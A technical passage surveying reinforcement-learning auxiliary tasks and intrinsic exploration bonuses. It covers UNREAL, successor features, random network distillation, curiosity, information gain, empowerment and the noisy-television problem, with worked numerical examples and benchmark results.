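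The last component, value replay, uses stored experience to train the critic further on its existing task rather than adding a new one.

| Part of the loss | Data it learns from | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A3C's actor and critic | Fresh experience | 1 |
| Value replay | Replay buffer, natural frequencies | 1 |
| Pixel control | Replay buffer | 0.01 to 0.1 in Labyrinth |
| Reward prediction | Replay buffer, half from just before a reward | 1 |

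On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person game of mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score and A3C averaged 54%. UNREAL also reached A3C's best score about ten times faster. On 57 Atari games it averaged 880% of the expert score, a record in 2016. The median was 250%, so a few games with very high scores account for much of that average. These averages come from the three best training runs in a large sweep of settings, so they describe well-tuned agents. But UNREAL was less sensitive to its settings than A3C.

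Adding any one of the three components to A3C improved its performance, and adding all three improved it most. One of the three, value replay, reuses experience without introducing a new task, so some of the gain came from that reuse.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared three auxiliary tasks on three maze levels, adding each one separately to A3C and retuning the settings each time. Reconstructing the input image sped up early learning but left the final score below that of plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the change worked best. They attribute the poor result to reconstruction focusing the network on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely in view.

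### What a prediction makes the network keep

The pixel-control outputs are examples of general value functions. A general value function works like an ordinary one but replaces the reward with any signal c, called the cumulant, and may have its own discount and policy:

ψ(s) = c(s) + γ × the expected ψ(s′).

In 2011, Richard Sutton and colleagues presented Horde, an architecture that learned many value functions at once. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that each value function had its own weights. Learning one therefore couldn't improve the features available to another, so the value functions were not auxiliary tasks in the sense used here.

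The corridor shows how learning such predictions before any reward arrives can help. Let the cumulant be 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, so that ψ is the discounted number of visits to cell 3. For an agent moving at random, ψ is 0.550, 0.672, 0.943 and 1.425 from cells 0 to 3, and the agent can learn these numbers without any reward. A random move from cell 3 earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Once the agent has discovered this, it can halve the four numbers to get the value of every cell under the random policy. Those values rise towards the goal, so an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the higher value follows the best policy. Without the predictions, the agent would have to update its value estimates back from the goal one cell at a time.

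A full set of these predictions, one for every state, is called the successor representation. A large environment has too many states for this, so the network has fewer features than predictions to make. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues worked out which features the network learns in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They assume, as is common in practice, that every output is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer.

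Suppose there are four states and three targets to predict, but room for only one feature.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Target B | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Target C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A feature that separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4 fits A and B exactly but misses C, leaving a total squared error of 4. A feature that separates odd from even states fits C but leaves an error of 32. Training on these targets therefore favours the first feature. If the main task depends on whether the state is odd or even, these auxiliary tasks discourage the agent from learning the feature it needs.

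In general, when the outputs learn from complete observed returns, the features that remain after training are the leading left singular vectors of the table of targets, which are the patterns across states that account for most of the variation in the table. This may explain why image reconstruction did poorly in Labyrinth. The walls and floors there shimmer and pulse, so much of the variation in the pixels has nothing to do with reward.

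Most agents use temporal-difference learning, in which the target for one state includes the network's current estimate for the next, instead of waiting for complete returns. Le Lan and colleagues show that this changes which features the network learns. The network tends toward an invariant subspace of the environment's transitions, meaning a set of features whose expected values one step later are weighted sums of those same features. Among such sets, training favours the ones that persist longest as the agent moves. In a building, for example, an agent changes rooms less often than it changes floor tiles, so the network is more likely to learn features that represent the room.

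The two methods agree when every move is as likely as its reverse. When states follow each other in a one-way loop, the features may never settle. With three states and two features, for example, the features rotate forever, although Le Lan and colleagues prove that every position in the rotation is equally good for learning the main value.

The theory assumes a fixed policy and features that training can adjust separately for each state, whereas updating a real network changes the features of many states at once, and its policy also changes during training. In simulations with known transitions, the learned features matched the theory's predictions. In two small control problems, pretraining the features on general value functions sped up later learning. The two best sets of cumulants both reflected how the environment's states lead to one another.

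### When the auxiliary task gets in the way

Shared layers can improve at one task and get worse at another. Suppose there are two shared parameters, the main loss has gradient (1, 0) and the auxiliary loss has gradient (−0.6, 0.8). Training takes a small step against the weighted sum of the two. The resulting fall in the main loss is proportional to the inner product of that sum with the main gradient:

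- With no auxiliary task, the progress on the main task is 1.
- At weight 1, the sum is (0.4, 0.8) and progress falls to 0.4.
- At weight 2, the sum is (−0.2, 1.6) and progress is −0.2, so the main task gets worse.

The break-even weight is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. However, a weight that works at one point in training may fail at another. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary task helps. At θ = 5, their gradients are equal and opposite, so training on the unweighted sum stops there, with the main loss still at 25.

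To fix this, they compute the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at every step and ignore the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative. In the two-parameter example the cosine is −0.6, so the rule drops the auxiliary task and progress returns to 1. They prove that training with this rule still converges on the main task if the steps are small enough, but they can't guarantee that it converges faster.

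In the main reinforcement-learning tests, the auxiliary task was to imitate a teacher. The teacher learned in small grid worlds with rewards of 5 and 10. The rewards of 10 were then removed before a new agent was trained, so the teacher's advice was partly right and partly wrong. After 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 such worlds, an agent that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1, one that also added the imitation loss scored 1, and agents that used the gradient comparison scored about 3. When the teacher was perfect, though, adding the losses worked better than comparing gradients, because noise in the gradients caused the comparison to filter out good advice.

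A deeper limitation, which Du and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rule judges the auxiliary task by its immediate effect, while a step that briefly harms the main task might build features that help later. An auxiliary gradient that points in exactly the same direction as the main one only acts like a higher learning rate, so perfect agreement doesn't show that the auxiliary task is useful. The comparison is also least informative before the first reward, when the main gradient contains no information about the task and help from an auxiliary task is most needed.

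Auxiliary tasks can themselves be learned. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) uses a second network that reads observations from the next few steps and outputs cumulants and discounts, which define what the agent must predict. The agent trains for several updates on both its main task and these predictions. The algorithm then calculates how the second network's outputs affected the main loss over those updates, and adjusts that network to lower the loss.

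Veeriah and colleagues first ran a test in which only the auxiliary predictions could train the shared features. The resulting policies were optimal in two grid worlds. On a few Atari games, they matched an ordinary agent's final score but took longer to reach it. Under the same restriction, UNREAL's pixel control and reward prediction tasks led to almost no learning on Atari, so they evidently work only as a supplement to the main loss.

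The gains were less consistent when the main loss also trained the features, as it does in normal use. None of the auxiliary tasks beat the ordinary agent on all 57 games. On the ten games where pixel control helped most, the learned tasks brought large gains in six, small gains in two and losses in two. The method is also sensitive to its settings, such as how many updates ahead it looks. Looking only one or two updates ahead produced useless features in a grid world, but looking further ahead takes more memory and computation.

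### Self-prediction and world models

Agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly use one broad kind of auxiliary task, which is to predict what happens next. In self-prediction, the target is the network's own features at the next step. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a simple form of the loss:

| f(φ(x, a)) − φ(x′, a′) |²

Here φ(x, a) stands for the features of the current observation and action, φ(x′, a′) for those of the next pair, and f is a small predictor. Predicting features avoids having to reconstruct every pixel, but the network can make perfect predictions by giving every situation the same features, which makes them useless.

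MR.Q, the agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), has two safeguards against learning identical features for every state. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target features, and the learned features must also predict the next reward and whether the episode ends. Identical features can't predict rewards that vary, but this second safeguard is weak when the reward is sparse.

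Fujimoto and colleagues also give a reason these predictions suit the main task. If weighted sums of the features accurately predict the reward and the next features, then a weighted sum of them also predicts the value accurately. The value's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a combination of the two prediction errors. With a discount γ of 0.99, that factor is 100, so the guarantee is loose. The working agent also departs from the theorem in several ways, and experiments showed that it needs these departures. The table gives the average change in score after each modification.

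| Modification | Walking robots (Gym) | Control suite, joint readings | Control suite, camera images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the predictive losses | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Take targets from the current network, not the slow copy | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Return to the theorem's version | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |

Scores are scaled so that a change of 1 equals an older algorithm's score on Gym, the maximum score on the control suite, and human performance on Atari. Removing the predictive losses lowered scores on all four benchmarks. Scores fell more when the agent received exact joint readings than when it saw the same 28 tasks through a camera, so these losses do more than help a network interpret images. On both versions of the control suite, using predictive losses without the slow copy gave lower scores than using no predictive losses.

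Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MR.Q on 200 tasks at once and compared it with Newt, an agent that also plans with its learned model. MR.Q led by 0.11 to 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished close together. On 28 new tasks, MR.Q scored 0.62 after brief further training and Newt scored 0.55. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good features matter more than planning. Their control experiment weakens that argument, because an agent with neither predictive losses nor an encoder (the part of the network that computes shared features) also matched or beat Newt in the four domains where they tested it. A cleaner comparison added predictive features to PPO, a standard algorithm, in two simulated-robot tasks. These features improved results at all four network sizes, whereas enlarging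 the network without them helped little or not at all.

A world model can use the same predictions to generate training data as well as to shape features. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns to reconstruct its input and to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode continues. Its actor and critic then train on sequences that the model generates. With one set of settings, DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a planned sequence of easier tasks.

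Its predecessor provides some evidence on which predictions matter. In one test in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), image reconstruction shaped the features without any influence from reward prediction. Scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed level on 18. Reconstruction thus worked much better here than in UNREAL's mazes, perhaps because single pixels often matter in Atari games and the backgrounds are usually plain. According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), reconstruction can still make an agent focus on striking but irrelevant details. Earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction consistently did worse on hard benchmarks, but the lab's Dreamer-CDP closes the gap by predicting features instead.

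The benefit of an auxiliary loss varies a great deal. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Removing the future-prediction loss from the robot policy *PLaW-VLA* (2026) lowered its success rate by 1.1 percentage points in one set of tests and 5.1 in another. For the robot policy in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026), whether the auxiliary loss helped depended on what it predicted. Predicting masks that mark out parts of the image raised the success rate by 0.8 points with little training data and 1.5 with the full set. Predicting optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, lowered it by 1.3 and 0.7 points, respectively.

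The largest recent effects come from agents that plan with a world model called LeWM, which predicts features instead of pixels. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an auxiliary loss raised the success rate from 91.2% to 95.2% on a block-pushing task, and from 1.1% to 81.2% on a task with three balls. The evidence in *DWM* (2026) is weaker. The success rate rose from 36% to 44% as the weight of one auxiliary loss tripled, but each setting had only 50 attempts, so the difference is four successes.

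Such a planner can be given a picture of the desired outcome instead of a reward. It then searches for actions whose predicted features are close to those of the picture. If the features omit a ball's position, matching them doesn't require moving the ball. An auxiliary loss in this kind of agent therefore affects the goal itself, which it could not do in UNREAL. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) uses this effect by having the designer list the quantities that determine whether an attempt succeeds. During training, an extra output must recover each quantity from both the current and the predicted features. The planner still uses only the goal picture, not these outputs, but its features now contain what the designer's criterion measures. The designer must know those quantities and be able to measure them in the training data, which is much of what writing a reward would have required.

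## Reward bonuses for novelty, surprise, information and control

An intrinsic bonus gives an agent an incentive to seek out something new. UNREAL's auxiliary tasks improved the agent's features but gave it no such incentive. With a bonus, the agent maximises the main reward plus βi, where i is the bonus and β is its weight. The training program computes i from the agent's own experience, so the designer doesn't have to know where the goal is or what progress towards it looks like.

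The weight can change over time because a persistent bonus may change which policy is best, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 for entering cell 1 made it best to step in and out of that cell forever. With a bonus of b, this loop returns about 5.26b and walking straight to the end returns b + 0.729, so the two are equal when b is about 0.171. If a designer starts at 0.5 and gradually lowers the weight, "go right" becomes the best policy again once the bonus drops below 0.171.

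In a real task, nobody knows that threshold in advance. If the weight falls too quickly, the agent returns to undirected wandering before finding the main reward. If it falls too slowly, the agent spends much of its training collecting bonuses. Many designers therefore prefer a bonus that shrinks by itself as the agent gains experience, and the main types of bonus differ in what makes them shrink.

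### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

i(s) = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits so far, including the present one. Suppose the agent in the corridor has visited cells 0 to 3 a total of 16, 9, 4 and 1 times. The bonuses for its latest visits were 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, so they rise towards the unexplored end, where the main reward is still zero everywhere the agent has been.

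The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It therefore tracks how much the agent has yet to learn about what happens in that state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) describe two results about this rate in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. Strehl and Littman's 2008 algorithm, which adds a bonus of this size for each action in each state, has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N can offer the same kind of guarantee.

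Counting fails when states rarely repeat. Two frames of a video game may differ only in the position of one enemy, and a plain count treats both as completely new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each observation based on those it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on x once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, with N̂ occurrences of x among n̂ observations, then

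ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If observing x once more raises the model's probability for x from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or 1.94, and the bonus is about 0.72. If the probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. A new observation can get a high pseudo-count if the model represents it as similar to familiar ones.

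Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their agent alternated between long periods of waiting and long periods of walking. By the end it had been at the starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero on the first crossing, grew with later crossings, and stayed below the one for the start. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them also differed from the real ratio, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking situations by familiarity than for measuring how familiar each one is.

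Even an accurate count does not measure relevance. A clock in the corner of the screen makes every frame new, so an agent can earn the bonus by standing still unless the density model generalises across the clock's digits.

### Prediction error

A second approach rewards the agent for mispredicting the results of its actions. The most direct version trains a network to predict the next camera image and uses the prediction error as the bonus. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the flaw with leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they don't affect it.

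Their remedy, the intrinsic curiosity module, predicts features instead of pixels and chooses the features with care. An inverse model looks at the encoder's features for two consecutive images, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder for this task favours features that depend on the agent's actions, and leaves don't help with the guess. A forward model then takes φ(s) and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). The bonus is its error:

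i = (η/2)·|φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)|²

where η sets the scale. With η = 1, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) when the true features are (0.6, 0.2) earns (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. As the forward model learns this part of the environment, the error and the bonus shrink.

Pathak and colleagues tested the curiosity module in a nine-room maze based on the video game Doom. The agent earned 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C never learned the task alone but learned it quickly with the module. From 350 steps away, the curious agent solved the task in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. A version that predicted pixels never solved it. They also replaced the bonus with random numbers, and no agent trained that way reached the vest. The improvement therefore came from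 what the bonus measured, not just from adding noise to the reward.

The bonus can also run out before the agent has finished exploring. An agent trained by curiosity alone on the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 on the third level with no further training. After more curiosity training on that level, the average fell to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past one hard spot and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

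### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to use prediction error without predicting the future at all. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer creates a target network f with random weights and never trains it. It turns any observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor f̂, receives the same observation and tries to output the same numbers.
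3. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs, |f̂(x) − f(x)|².
4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the observations that the agent has just collected.

The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are the same every time an observation recurs, so the predictor can learn them. Suppose the target outputs 1.2 for some observation, the predictor starts at 0, and each visit halves the gap. The bonus is the square of the gap, so it is 1.44 on the first visit, 0.36 on the second and 0.09 on the third. An unfamiliar observation still produces a large error.

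This only works if the predictor does not copy the target network too well, because a perfect copy would make no errors on new observations either. Burda and colleagues tested for this problem using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so it did measure how familiar the digit was.

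Adding the bonus to a game score raised a further problem, which they illustrate with a player called Alice who tries a risky jump to reach a secret room. If her expected return drops to zero whenever the game ends, she will be too cautious to explore, even though failing only means replaying familiar parts. Their agent therefore counts future bonuses across the end of a game but stops counting main rewards there. If main rewards also carried over, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The critic estimates the value of each kind of reward separately, and the agent acts on the sum.

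The bonus also affected what the agent did after it had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge. It often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain hard to predict because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This preference for danger would be undesirable where safety matters.

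### Information gain

A large error can mean that the agent lacks knowledge or that the outcome is random. Information gain separates the two. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ, the unknown facts about how its environment works, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The expected bonus for an action is the expected fall in uncertainty:

i = H(θ | D) − E[H(θ | D, s′)]

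where D is the data so far, s′ is the next observation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the exact relation to prediction error. If the agent's model makes correct Bayesian predictions, then

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise.

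Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Four cases show how the terms divide, in bits:

| Action | Expected surprise | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a switch that either always works or never does, at even odds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Press the same switch again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin that is either fair or two-headed, at even odds | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

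An agent rewarded for surprise gains as much reward from tossing a coin it knows is fair as from trying an untested switch, and it can keep earning that reward by tossing the coin forever. An agent rewarded for information gain tries the switch once to learn what it does, but ignores the coin because more tosses would give it no new information. Caron and colleagues prove that information bonuses fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics and rewards.

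Bonuses proportional to immediate information gain may fade too fast, however. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for suitable density models, the information gained from an observation is at most 1/N̂. Kolter and Ng's result implies that an agent whose bonus shrinks this fast explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

The other difficulty is computing the information gain, because exact Bayesian inference is infeasible in any rich environment. VIME (2016) approximates this inference with a neural network that keeps a distribution over its weights. In Pathak and colleagues' maze, with the start 270 steps from the goal, VIME's average score was 46.1% and the curiosity module's was 100%, although the two used different learning algorithms. Another approximation trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Models trained on the same noise converge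 on the same average, so their disagreement fades even where outcomes stay random, but they can also agree too soon. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, used an ensemble of value estimates, found that its disagreement had collapsed to around 10⁻⁷, and based the bonus on visit counts instead.

Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, could provide the bonus with little computation. Such a model can adapt its predictions to the history in its input without retraining. Their proposed reward compares how well the model predicts the rest of the episode with an observation present and with it masked out. They proved that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. One reason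 is that seeing the current state helps the model predict the next one even when it reveals nothing new about the environment's rules. In a narrower class of environments, where each result depends on the action and the hidden facts but not on the current state, their reward approaches the information gain over long episodes. This class can include choosing a series of laboratory measurements, but not moving through a building.

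### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards the agent for being where its actions make a difference. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows:

i(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ ; oₙ)

The maximum is over all ways of randomising the actions. The mutual information I is the number of bits that the final observation reveals about which actions the agent chose.

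In cell 1 of the corridor, left and right lead to different cells, so one action gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With two actions, the agent can end up in cell 0, 1 or 3, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A cell with no exits would give 0 bits.

Each of the cells 0 to 3 has an empowerment of exactly 1 bit for a single action, so the bonus does not guide the agent towards the goal and can even make the agent avoid it. Suppose the agent receives β times its empowerment at every step. If it never reaches the goal, its return is β/(1 − 0.9) = 10β. If it goes straight to the goal, it collects the bonus only four times, for a return of 3.44β + 0.729. If β is above 1/9, the best policy is to avoid the goal, because the episode ends there and the agent loses all control. Unlike the other bonuses, empowerment does not shrink with familiarity, so here only a low or falling weight can prevent the problem.

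### The noisy television

The standard hard case for all of these bonuses is a television that shows random pictures. The agent can never predict the next picture and learns nothing useful by watching. Whether it keeps watching depends on the bonus and on details of the television.

A bonus for errors in predicting pixels keeps an agent watching television static indefinitely. The curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues avoids this problem when the agent can't influence the television. When they replaced 40% of their agent's view with white noise, it still solved a maze from 270 steps away, while a version rewarded for pixel-prediction errors struggled.

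A television with a remote control defeats that protection. When one of the agent's actions changes the channel, the inverse model can identify that action from the change in picture, so the features now have to include the picture. The forward model can't predict which picture will come next, so the agent can produce a new error each time it changes the channel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the farthest room. Curious agents usually learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding one slowed learning drastically, though some agents still reached the goal after long training.

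Pathak and colleagues list count-based methods among those that white noise traps, while *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites experiments in small grid worlds in which a count-based method reliably avoided noisy televisions. Both can be right, because the bonus shrinks only when pictures repeat. If a television has ten pictures, an agent that watches for 1,000 steps sees each about 100 times, and the bonus falls to 0.1. A screen of 100 pixels, each black or white at random, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so in practice none repeats and a plain count gives the full bonus every time.

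Random network distillation should depend on repetition in a similar way. Its target is a fixed function of the picture, so showing the pictures in random order doesn't matter, and the predictor soon learns the target's outputs for ten pictures. Endless new pictures would keep the bonus high until the predictor learned to generalise across them.

Information gain falls to zero once the agent knows that the television's pictures are random. Empowerment is zero if the agent can't affect the television. If the agent has a remote control that switches to one of ten channels at random, the choice of whether to press it gives about 0.76 bits of empowerment, less than the 1 bit from an ordinary light switch. An agent rewarded for empowerment is therefore not especially drawn to a remote-controlled television, but it doesn't lose interest in it either.

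The trap also occurs in environments without a television. Researchers often make Atari games slightly random with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. For comparison with random network distillation, Burda and colleagues trained an agent whose predictor forecast the random features of the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it unpredictable whether the next step would cross the boundary, so the prediction error there never went away.

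Early researchers proposed rewarding learning progress, which is the drop in an agent's prediction error, instead of the error itself. Learning progress is zero for pure noise but takes a lot of computation to measure. Furutanpey and Dustdar also subtract a penalty for noise, so that an agent with nothing left to learn prefers predictable surroundings. They have tested this in two small grid worlds.

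### Results on video games

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, became the main test of exploration bonuses because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero on average. With a pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million.

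Random network distillation then raised the average score above the human level. Burda and colleagues trained agents on six hard games for nearly two billion frames each, using PPO alone, PPO with the distillation bonus, and PPO with the bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's features.

| Game | PPO alone | With random network distillation | With next-step prediction error | Average human |
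|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In one longer training run, the agent visited all 24, finished the level once and scored 17,500. Even agents that maximised only the bonus consistently found more than half the rooms.

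A puzzle with keys stopped most runs from finishing the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and every door uses up a key. The last room is behind two doors, so a player has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is enough to make an agent try out nearby objects, but not to make it plan a sacrifice over a long stretch of play.

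These scores were records in 2018, but later agents have beaten them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which also uses a random-network bonus, passed the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including this one.

Agents trained on curiosity alone often learn to play games tolerably well. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents without the main reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only for staying alive gets a high score. Agents using the curiosity module's features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using fixed random features did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but some agents did much better. One found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played each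 other at Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

Curious agents probably score well as much because of how games are designed as because of curiosity itself. Game designers reward progress with new scenery and challenges, so seeking novelty tends to raise the score. Losing a life returns the player to a familiar starting screen, so a curious agent learns to avoid dying. The agents did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, perhaps because seeking novelty doesn't raise the score in those games. Factories and hospitals aren't designed to reward novelty in this way.

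Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether bonuses that help in Montezuma's Revenge also help in other games. They separately added pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trained every agent for 200 million frames, and compared the agents that used bonuses with a Rainbow agent that used ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action.

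On the game used for tuning, the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points, and a 2016 version of pseudo-counts did as well as the newer methods, with about 5,000. On the other five hard games, the bonuses showed no clear advantage over ε-greedy exploration, which scored much higher than they did on Gravitar. Pseudo-counts lowered the score on three of four easy games, while the other two bonuses only matched exploration by random actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier progress came from better learning algorithms, since the papers that introduced the bonuses had often paired them with different agents and longer training.

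The comparison covers ten games, but it gave random network distillation about a tenth of the frames that Burda and colleagues had used and left out their separate value estimates. It therefore doesn't refute their score on Montezuma's Revenge, though it does show that success on that game is weak evidence about other tasks. Burda and colleagues' own results fit this conclusion, because their bonus brought large gains in three of the six games and little or nothing in the rest.

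### The alarm environment

A low score may mean that training failed to find the policy that maximises the reward, or that maximising the reward doesn't involve much exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) rules out the first possibility by working out the optimal policies exactly.

In their environment, the agent operates a machine fitted with an alarm. The alarm either goes off a single time, after a delay the agent doesn't know, or stays silent forever. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then stays off. In play mode, the display never shows this, but it stays on and responds to button presses with a digit that the agent controls and a random colour. The agent knows the rule behind the digits and colours from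 the start, so it has nothing to learn from them. After startup, display observations alternate with alarm observations, and the agent notices the alarm if it rings in either mode.

Inspection is therefore the only action that reveals anything the agent couldn't find out anyway. Viteri and colleagues make this precise by asking whether someone who has the record of one policy could fake the record of another, with the right probabilities, without knowing which kind of alarm the machine has. Someone with an inspecting agent's record can fake a playing agent's by copying the alarm signals and making up the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because the alarm may still ring later, however long a playing agent has heard nothing. The faker has to guess what inspection would have reported, and for one of the two kinds of alarm the guess is wrong at least half the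 time. If a policy inspects with probability s, the unavoidable error is (1 − s)/2, so every policy that might skip inspection is strictly worse by this standard than one that always inspects.

Several standard bonuses nevertheless favour skipping it:

| Reward | Best policies | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count bonus | Skip inspection | Total over any fixed number of steps from 64 upwards |
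| Surprise at observations | Skip inspection | Any discount below 1 |
| Empowerment | Skip inspection | Any discount below 1, or the long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect | Any fixed number of steps, or any discount below 1 |

The count bonus goes wrong because the machine produces only four different observations, and in inspection mode the agent almost always sees the same blank one. Over 100 steps, an inspecting agent's bonuses of 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … add up to at most about 20. An agent in play mode can collect about 30 by spreading its observations over several labels, each with its own slowly shrinking bonus.

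The startup choice doesn't affect the surprise bonus at first, because the first observation carries 2 bits in either mode. After that, each observation of the display adds 1 bit in play mode, from the random colour, and none in inspection mode, so surprise favours play mode. Empowerment also favours play mode, because the digit responds to the buttons. An agent rewarded for either one therefore chooses play mode and gives up the one useful fact.

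An information-gain bonus doesn't reward watching the display, because the agent already knows how the display works and learns nothing from it. But if the agent adds up its information gain over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy earns exactly 2 bits, and inspection no longer has an advantage. After ten silent alarm observations, an agent that started with even odds puts the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, so on average waiting eventually settles the question too. It doesn't do so in every case, because the alarm may be one that rings at the eleventh observation.

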